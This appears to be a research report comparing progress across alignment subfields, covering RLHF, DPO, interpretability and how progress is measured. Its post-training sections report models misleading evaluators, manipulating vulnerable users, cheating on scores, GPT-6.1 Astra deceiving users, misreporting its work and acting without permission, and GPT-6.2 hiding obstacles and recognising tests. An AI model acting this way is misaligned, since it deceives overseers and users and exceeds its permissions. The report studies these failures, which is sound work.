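Scientific errors also get corrected only if someone checks the results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers: four on RLHF, three on adversarial testing and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny, Navaie coded it alone, and a new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own results. None of the six papers on RLHF and interpretability reported worst-case or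 adversarial results, while the other four did.

If replications are this rare, the reason may be that researchers get too little money or credit for doing them, rather than that the checks are difficult. Post-training and interpretability experiments can often be repeated, at least by researchers with access to the models. Funders could pay for repeat experiments, but replicating an agent foundations theorem would only confirm the proof.

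## Choosing a measure of progress

The comparison also needs a measure of progress, and there are at least six candidates. Someone could count a subfield's papers and posts, count citations, or track scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests run on successive models. They could also check whether developers use the subfield's methods in released models, ask experts, or judge how far researchers have got with the problem they set themselves. Which subfield comes first depends on the measure used.

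### Counting papers and posts

Arb Research's 2025 review lists the year's outputs under each agenda. Sparse coding has 44, reverse engineering 33, post-training proper 16, agent foundations 10, debate 6 and weak-to-strong generalisation 4. More than 500 people work on post-training, several times as many as on sparse coding, yet its list is about a third as long. This gap is unlikely to reflect a difference in progress, because the lists depend heavily on who publishes and on how the reviewers searched and sorted.

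Company engineers often have reasons not to publish. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that a method can make a model both safer and more useful, so publishing it may help competitors or foreign governments. Sometimes researchers don't want to write a paper. Interpretability results raise relatively few problems when published, and academics can often produce them without access to the largest models.

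The reviewers' search probably favored some subfields too. According to Shallow Review, they looked for preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, followed about 120 safety researchers, and collected posts from two forums where agent foundations researchers often write. A paper on tuning a chatbot to follow instructions could easily have none of those terms in its title or abstract.

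The categories matter even more, because post-training's 16 outputs cover only methods that modify a model after its initial training, while the estimate of 500 people covers a wider group of agendas. The table compares narrow counts with wide ones that include the neighbouring agendas.

| Subfield | Narrow count | Wide count | What the wide count adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-based post-training | 16 | 43 | Five related agendas, such as steering a model through its prompt |
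| Interpretability | 77 (sparse coding and reverse engineering) | 202 | The other 12 interpretability agendas |
| Scalable oversight | 10 (debate and weak-to-strong generalisation) | 22 | Supervising AIs that improve AIs; asymptotic guarantees |
| Agent foundations | 10 | 37 | Four neighbouring theoretical agendas |

Agent foundations ties with scalable oversight on the narrow count. On the wide count, it is well ahead of scalable oversight and almost level with post-training, which has more than ten times as many people. The wide counts also include duplicates. For example, five of the 27 outputs that post-training gains on the wide count have "debate" in their titles and arguably belong to scalable oversight.

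Outputs also vary in how much work they represent. One entry under the theoretical agendas is an entire forum category, and one of debate's six entries is a sequence of posts. Some entries were wrong at first. Someone from AE Studio, a company in the review, pointed out that three of the company's listed papers had invented titles, though the links worked. The list now has the correct titles.

Comparisons between years are also unreliable. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The field grows by around 20% a year, which would have raised 300 links to only about 360, so most of the increase seems to come from a more thorough search. The 2024 edition warned that "activity is not the same as progress", after a commenter argued that the length of such a list would mislead people.

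Other counts rank the subfields differently. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put 31 under improving human feedback and 19 under interpretability, the reverse of the order in Arb Research's lists. But their human feedback category combines post-training with debate and other oversight methods, and they have no category for agent foundations. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) counts how often each of its labels applies to a body of papers. Ten interpretability labels were applied 526 times in total, compared with 78 for RLHF and similar training and 29 for scalable oversight. The label closest to agent foundations also covers ethical work on values and was applied 81 times.

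Even within one count of papers, a subfield's share can fall while its total rises. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, a study of how AI conferences treat racial harm, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%, but safety papers grew from about 35 a year to about 1,300, so the number on agent foundations rose from roughly six to roughly eight. Interpretability's share fell from 55.9% to 32.5%, while its papers rose from about 20 to about 420.

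### Citations, benchmarks, use and expert opinion

Citations at least reflect whether anyone noticed a paper. Counting them would probably favor post-training, since everyone who trains a chatbot has a reason to cite its methods, while agent foundations has few researchers to cite one another. But people also cite work they think is wrong, so a famous dispute can raise a subfield's total. Citation counts, like paper counts, also depend on how papers are sorted into subfields. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares areas of safety research by both measures, but several papers on sycophancy and persuasion, some of them well cited, ended up under alignment and other headings, so it has to list them separately.

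Benchmark scores more directly measure what a method achieves, but they can rise for reasons unrelated to safety research. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined track a model's general capabilities and the computing power used to train it. Scores for alignment and scalable oversight were highly correlated with capabilities. If oversight scores rise because models became more capable in general, the subfield gets credit for other people's work. By contrast, more capable models did worse on sycophancy, so a better sycophancy score would be stronger evidence that post-training researchers had made progress.

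A benchmark also covers only what its designers thought to test. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) studies ten failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. It checks for side effects only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, so a method that passes might still damage other abilities. It doesn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

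*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects more generally that if researchers could reliably measure the gap between a proxy and its target, they could use that measurement to build a better proxy. It concludes that for complex enough objectives, nobody can measure degrees of misalignment even in principle. That would rule out a precise score, though people may still be able to tell large gaps from small ones.

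Agent foundations has no comparable benchmarks, so this measure would either omit it or give it a score of zero. *Safetywashing* might support a score of zero, since it argues that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for safety research and should be replaced by empirical measurement. But starting a comparison from that view would determine the result for agent foundations in advance.

Use in released models is harder to inflate, because a developer that adopts a bad method bears the consequences. Post-training does best by far on this measure. Delaney and colleagues judge RLHF reasonably effective at keeping chatbots from giving offensive replies, and consider debate too undeveloped to help current systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading developer using scalable oversight protocols in production.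 The gap depends partly on what counts as oversight. Delaney and colleagues treat training on feedback from AI systems as one response to the oversight problem, and by that definition some oversight methods are already in commercial chatbots. Use also depends on what developers need now. A method for supervising systems more capable than people could work well and still go unused for years.

Experts can take such things into account. *Safety timelines*, a forum post on how long alignment might take to solve, draws on expert judgement but presents it as only one of many measures worth tracking. In agent foundations, most people qualified to judge the work either do it themselves or have rejected its premises. Experts also influence one another. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Sam Marks of Anthropic complains that alignment researchers defer to a small group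 of thought leaders because they have no agreed metric. He says the main feedback on a project is how well people receive the paper. An expert survey might therefore collect the same few opinions many times.

### Why checkable subfields look more successful

All five measures overstate the progress of checkable subfields relative to the others, because outsiders can more easily recognize an advance when the result is easy to check.

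Suppose two subfields each make ten real advances in a year. In the first, quick tests settle most claims, and observers recognise nine of the ten advances. In the second, nobody can run a decisive test, and observers recognise three. The first subfield appears three times as productive. A researcher studying whether checkability speeds up progress would find a strong relationship, although checkability has no effect on progress in this example.

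The number of recognised advances is the number of real ones multiplied by the share that observers recognise, here 0.9 for the first subfield and 0.3 for the second. The second subfield would need 30 real advances to match the first. Even if it doubled its output to 20, it would still appear to be behind, with six recognised advances to the first's nine. Correcting for this requires knowing both shares, and estimating them requires knowing how many advances went unnoticed.

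The bias can also look like a sudden improvement. If new models let the second subfield test its ideas for the first time, observers might go from recognising three of its advances to recognising nine. Recorded progress would triple that year even if the researchers had worked at a constant rate.

Weak checks can also inflate a subfield's total, because observers may accept results that are wrong. If they accepted six false advances in the second subfield, its total would rise to nine, equal to the first's. Paper counts are especially prone to this error because people can count a paper without establishing that it is right. The bias against hard-to-check subfields is therefore strongest for measures that require proof and less predictable for measures of attention.

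The published data probably have much of this bias. Arb Research's lists lean towards work that people can already write up, and Silva found that 94% of the safety papers accepted at the ten conferences rely on automated metrics. Whether conferences prefer such papers or researchers have little else to submit, a count of accepted papers will mostly cover work that a computer can score.

Marks proposes to address the problem by making more of the field measurable. Alignment auditing means examining a model for hidden goals and other worrying behaviour. He would judge an auditing tool by how much it improves the success rate of AI agents that carry out audits. This would help most in interpretability, where rival techniques often come with their own custom tests. Marks admits that open-ended audits have only one high-quality test model so far, and that its makers planted the fault in it.

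One commenter objected that the most important science introduces new concepts, which nobody can compare numerically with the old ones, and that a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people. Marks replied that a real insight should let someone solve a problem that others can't, as atomic physicists showed in 1945. The commenter answered that the bigger the advance, the harder it is to name that problem beforehand, citing Darwin's theory of evolution. Marks's argument is stronger where researchers already know what success would look like, as in auditing. The objection is stronger for agent foundations, where researchers are still trying to define the problem.

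### Grading each subfield against its own goal

No available measure escapes the bias, but judging movement on each subfield's own stated goal reduces it. This measure gives no credit for the number of papers, and none for success at something the researchers weren't trying to do. Most of the goals can come from the "theory of change" that Arb Research gives for each agenda:

- Post-training: make a model behave as people want, including in situations that its training did not cover.
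- Interpretability: understand a model's internal workings well enough to predict what it will do in new situations and to find hidden goals.
- Scalable oversight: supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, and know when the supervision is failing.
- Agent foundations: work out rigorously what an agent is and what it means for one to be aligned, then use this to design safe systems.

Three grades are about as many as the evidence will support.

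| Grade | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 1. Little movement | Researchers have clarified the problem or built tools for studying it, but have not shown that they can achieve any part of the goal, or their claims to have done so failed later tests. |
| 2. Partial movement | Researchers have achieved part of the goal, or all of it under easier conditions, such as small models, planted faults or questions with known answers. At least one other group has confirmed the result or successfully built on it. |
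| 3. Substantial movement | Researchers achieve most of the goal with current leading models in realistic conditions. Separate groups agree that they do, and can say where the methods still fail. |

Grade 2 accepts successful reuse as well as formal replication because replications appear so rare that requiring them might put every subfield in grade 1.

The grader judges each subfield against the goal its researchers stated at the start of the period, so that it can't raise its grade by adopting an easier goal halfway through. When the evidence fits two grades, the grader records both. For example, if agent foundations has produced a concept that may turn out to be essential but that nobody can yet test, it gets "1–2" rather than 1. Otherwise the lack of a test would count as a lack of progress, which is the mistake in the invented example. Some bias remains, because grades 2 and 3 require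 other people's agreement.

A second measure of progress is whether people outside the subfield rely on its results for their own purposes, such as training a product or deciding whether a model is safe to release. Citing a paper does not count. The grader should report this measure separately from the first, because averaging them would hide the cases where they differ. If results are widely used but the grader finds little progress, that would suggest researchers have improved a commercially valuable proxy. If the grader finds progress but nobody outside the subfield uses it, the results might not be needed yet, or the grader might have been too generous.

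This measure has drawbacks. The goals differ in difficulty, so a 2 for agent foundations, which aims for a general theory of agents, would be a larger achievement than a 2 for a subfield with a narrower aim. The grades can show whether money or checkability helps researchers achieve their goals, but not which subfield has done most for safety. With four subfields and three grades, at least two subfields must tie unless a range separates them, so the scale can't be expected to give a full ranking.

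It is also too coarse to show most changes within a year or two. Counts of papers are still useful for tracking those changes if each subfield is compared only with its own past. As long as observers recognise a constant share of a subfield's advances, the size of that share doesn't affect the proportional change, so a fall from nine recognised advances to six and a fall from three to two both mean that advances fell by a third. The hardest omission to fix is the one Marks's critic had in mind, because a subfield would get no credit for a discovery that showed its original goal to be the wrong one.

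## Preference-based post-training: large commercial budgets and fast feedback

Preference-based post-training has the largest budget and the quickest checks of the four subfields, so it should advance quickly whether funding or checkability drives progress. To distinguish the two explanations, we can check whether models' behaviour in unfamiliar situations has improved as much as their ratings.

### How comparisons train a model

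A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions. Developers first train it on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. This produces a usable assistant, but writing ideal answers is slow. People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one themselves, and RLHF relies on such comparisons.

The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a judge picks the better one. The judge may be a contractor with written guidelines or another language model with a list of principles to apply. Developers then use many of these choices to fit a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 to rank competitors from the results of paired contests. If answers A and B have scores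 r(A) and r(B), the model's probability that the judge prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. When the judge did choose A, the loss for that comparison is

L = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

and fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the average loss is as low as possible. A reward model that put A one point ahead has a loss of 0.31, while one that put A a point behind has a loss of 1.31. Only the difference between scores enters the formula. A score therefore helps predict which of two answers a judge would choose, but it doesn't show whether either is any good.

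In the last step the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a restraint, this tends to produce strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model. The training maximises the average of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where y is an answer, π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives it, and π₀(y) is the probability that the original model would have given it. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The number β sets the price of moving. An answer that has become ten times as likely as before costs 2.3β.

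In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the reward model, a method they named direct preference optimization (DPO). They used the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. The best possible model gives each answer the probability

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Solving for the score gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. The term with Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves a formula that contains only the language model's own probabilities:

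L = −log σ(β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)))

If training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, this corresponds to an 80% preference for A when β = 1, but only 53% when β = 0.1. With the smaller β, the model's probabilities must change much more to fit the same choices. DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute, but in its basic form it learns only from answers already in the dataset, whereas a reward model can score new ones. Both methods also fit the judges' mistaken choices.

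### From a simulated backflip to InstructGPT

The method's modern form dates from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. People watched pairs of clips from video games and simulated robots, each lasting a second or two, and chose the one closer to the behaviour they wanted. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, without anyone writing a formula for a backflip. OpenAI's announcement also described a failure. A simulated hand that was meant to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators saw a single camera angle and rewarded this.

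Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) applied the same approach to a large language model at OpenAI. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. The resulting model, InstructGPT, was the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

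InstructGPT also improved on some measures other than the ratings. On a test of common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, it made up facts 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. The results for harm were weaker. With a prompt asking for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias. When the prompt asked for toxic text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's. The training had made the model better at following instructions, including bad ones. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted the model to the preferences of their contractors and of the researchers who wrote the guidelines. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

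### Why companies pay, and how soon they learn the result

InstructGPT had clear commercial appeal. A model a hundredth the size of GPT-3 is much cheaper to run, and customers can notice the improvement without knowing anything about alignment. The final training stage for the full-size model took less than 2% of the computing used in GPT-3's initial training. A company would do much of this work even with no interest in safety, which is one reason people dispute whether it counts as alignment research.

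Feedback is also fast. A reward model can score an answer almost instantly, so developers can track its scores during training. Human win rates, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the new model, take a little longer. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about three percentage points, small enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from a tie. If each comparison takes five minutes, 40 raters can finish in just over two hours.

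After that, developers can run an A/B test, in which a random share of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a test on one user in a thousand would have reached half a million people. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in the year or so since its launch, according to Simon Willison's (2025) summary of OpenAI's account of its process.

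### When higher scores meant worse answers

Fast feedback is useful only while higher scores mean better outputs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied when this stops being true. Having people grade every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model's scores as the gold standard in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

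The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far the model had moved as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original. One of their methods was to generate many answers and keep the one that the proxy scored highest. For that method, the change in the gold score closely followed

gold score = d(a − b·d)

where a reflects how much the early optimisation helps and b how quickly the damage builds up. The formula peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at d = a/b, so a developer who goes twice as far as the best stopping point loses the whole gain. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with b·log d in place of b·d.

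Larger reward models, and more comparisons to fit them, reduced the damage, which means that more money does let real improvement continue for longer. The drift penalty let the proxy score climb higher for a given distance from the original model but did not improve the gold score at that distance, so it worked much like stopping early. Because the gold standard was itself a model, the experiment can't show where human ratings would peak. A commercial developer has no gold score and sees only the proxy score rising unless it commissions a separate test.

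*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) describes a problem that more data from the same evaluators would not solve, because the evaluators themselves made the errors. Wen and colleagues trained models with RLHF on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge the answers. The training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. The trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence for their answers, and they wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and still passed the evaluators' own tests.

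Evaluators with more time would probably have caught more of these errors. But commercial raters also work quickly, which is much of the reason their judgements are cheap. Wen and colleagues could measure the effect only because they knew the right answers. The same training would have looked like a success on questions that nobody can answer independently.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive decisions. By 29 April the company had announced that it was withdrawing the update, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

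OpenAI gave a fuller explanation a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Developers usually train against a mixture of reward signals, and this update had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users as a group can favour agreeable answers, although a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI believed the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

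The offline evaluations that developers run before release looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought the model seemed "slightly off". The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that these testers had been told to look at tone and style, but their instructions didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and A/B tests and released the new version. It later conceded that the testers had noticed a blind spot, that its offline evaluations had not been broad or deep enough, and that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals.

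This account comes from OpenAI, and outsiders can't check it against the test data, but the company had little to gain by inventing an admission that its metrics had failed. The episode is also evidence for the value of quick feedback, since users noticed the flattery and the company reversed course within days.

Other faults may be harder for users to see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which Arb Research lists among the subfield's outputs, Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally, a pattern that would barely show up in an average over all users.

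### Ten failures with good tests

A broader set of tests could catch more of these problems, and developers could use it to try to fix them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and hallucination.

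Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score. It then shared the result with the others and tried again. The score came from three to five benchmarks for that fault. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

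closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method that left any one benchmark unchanged scored zero, even if it improved the others. Methods also failed if they significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy a stronger model's answers, and a monitor checked their code for violations.

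The agents' leading methods beat the untrained model for all ten faults on a separate benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also did better on almost every fault in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For power seeking, 95% of the agents' methods used some form of preference training, mostly DPO. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, however, the improvement did not generalise. OpenAI's evaluations had similarly been too narrow to catch flattery.

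Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents. The humans submitted a single proposal and never saw a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is inflated by luck. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, and the geometric mean makes such zeros likely for anyone who cannot revise. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and better incentives, might also have done better. The study presents the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

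Each agent's use of Claude cost about $4 an hour, so running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the graphics processors. The human researchers received $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for eight hours. These figures leave out the cost of building the tests, which the researchers say they validated extensively.

In a further trial, a weaker Claude model generated training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and with about 2,400 training examples, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the released model. Published training pipelines for open models have used hundreds of thousands of comparisons or more. The result fits an assumption that Arb Research attributes to people who favour iterative training, that alignment is a fairly superficial feature of a model. But the weaker model had been optimising for the same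 audit that produced the 65%, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but none of these attempts became a reported result. The researchers expect slow feedback to be a more serious limit. Some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and each experiment on them would take far longer than 30 minutes. The researchers suggest alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

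### The model OpenAI held back

Faults of this kind were part of the reason that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to do complex tasks with little human help, in September 2026, a month before its planned release. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, says that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes failed to say accurately what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking the user's permission, and at times tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

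The model had improved in another respect. It was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was finished, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within limits. One plausible explanation is that rewarding a model for finishing its work also rewards it for getting past obstacles, including limits the user intended. OpenAI had not identified the cause when it announced the decision. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that the company planned to investigate and to train the same underlying model further with rewards for the correct behaviour.

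Unlike in April 2025, the company's tests caught the problem before release, and it acted on the results at some commercial cost. Outsiders know little about those tests. Jain said that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the *Journal* did not say which ones. Passing such tests doesn't prove much either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the predecessor, cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

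OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi argues that similar scores therefore amount to losing ground, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. That is hard to confirm without a reliable view of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

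### Progress on the proxy and on the target

On the proxy, the subfield's success is beyond serious dispute, as InstructGPT's win rates and developers' routine use of preference training show.

The subfield's goal is for models to behave as people want even in situations their training did not cover. Against that goal, it earns a grade of 2, partial movement. The agents' repairs carried over to unseen benchmarks and larger models, so the gains were not limited to the original test. Leading models also follow ordinary instructions far more reliably than GPT-3 did. A grade of 3 would require meeting most of the goal in realistic conditions, and GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on two basic parts of it, reporting its work honestly and staying within its permissions. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company relied heavily on security and isolated test environments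 during research because it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

The gap between the two results fits the checkability explanation, although the target may just be harder to reach. GPT-6.1 Astra is also hard to reconcile with a simple version of that explanation, because OpenAI could measure both deception and overstepping well enough to stop a release, and the model still got worse on them as it got better at finishing tasks.

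## Interpretability: growing budgets and contested tests

A model that recognises a test can pass it without being safe, so interpretability researchers try to see how models reach their answers. The field has much less money than post-training but has grown quickly since 2020. For most of that time, researchers had no agreed way to tell a useful explanation from a plausible one. In 2025, several groups began testing their main tool on tasks with known answers, and it did badly.

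### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model represents every word or part of a word in a text as a list of numbers, its activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. Individual entries are hard to interpret because a single entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more concepts than it has entries by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern across the whole list. The patterns overlap but interfere little with each other when only a few concepts are active at once.

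A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that tries to recover these directions. It reads an activation x and gives a score z to each of a large number of candidate features, most of which should score zero. It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the features' directions d, plus a constant omitted here:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

A typical SAE for Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 features, 32 for each entry in the model's activation vector, and perhaps 80 to 320 are active at a time. To name a feature, researchers look at the passages that activate it, or have another language model do so. Early SAEs included features for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

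Training adjusts the SAE to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty, the sum of the scores multiplied by λ, which sets the penalty's strength. If λ is 0.1, an SAE with a squared error of 4 and scores totalling 30 has a loss of 7. Another with a squared error of 5 and scores totalling 10 has a loss of 6, so training favors it even though its copy is less accurate. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy activations very well while mixing many concepts into each feature. Some later designs penalize the number of active features instead, or fix that number in advance.

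This gave the subfield a number to improve. Researchers usually report the first term as explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Calculating it requires no human judgement, and training an SAE on a small model takes about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Researchers quickly introduced new designs, reporting that each copied the activations more accurately with the same number of active features. SAEs also grew, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes one with 16 million features.

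The number is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it is a proxy. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so nobody can check directly whether an SAE has found them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that a better copy doesn't necessarily mean better understanding. They argued that if SAEs advance understanding, they should help with a real task where success is hard to fake.

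### SAEs against simple probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had released a large public collection of SAEs, Gemma Scope, and wanted to know whether to keep investing in the method. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team reported a test of how well SAEs detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Probes need much less compute than SAEs, but they require labelled examples of what they are meant to detect.

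The team trained both methods on about 4,000 requests, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. It then tested them on 3,850 requests from other sources, with new jailbreaks. Some test requests only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The researchers expected SAEs to do better on these unfamiliar requests, because a classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

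The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar requests and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A classifier using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 features fitted it well but did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar requests, so the SAE was discarding relevant information.

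The team acknowledged that the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. An SAE feature that responded to question marks had shown that only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers removed such clues before the comparison, and without the SAE's help the linear probe might have relied on them. Harmful intent may also be a human category that the model does not represent as a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE could do worse than the probe.

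The team would not have changed direction because of one task, but other groups were getting similar results. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAEs to five standard methods improved results on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they chose the method that did best on a validation set, then scored it on separate test data. With plenty of data, they chose an SAE for 14 of the tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement when examples were scarce or unbalanced. They did worse than ordinary probes when many labels were wrong, and often generalised worse on eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data.

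Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, so the two were not fully independent. But both researchers had worked on SAEs for years, so they had little reason to want this result. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the 113-task study, describes how promising early results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative.

DeepMind's team deprioritised basic research on SAEs. It kept them as one tool among several and moved towards other work, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models trained to deceive. It also speculated that the whole field had over-invested in SAEs.

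### AxBench and a partial rebuttal

Researchers could also use SAEs to steer a model. If a feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge, raising its score should make the model write about the bridge. Steering is a stronger test than detection because it shows whether the feature affects what the model does.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for both jobs on Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean, so a zero on any rating made the overall score zero.

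| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns one direction per concept from examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
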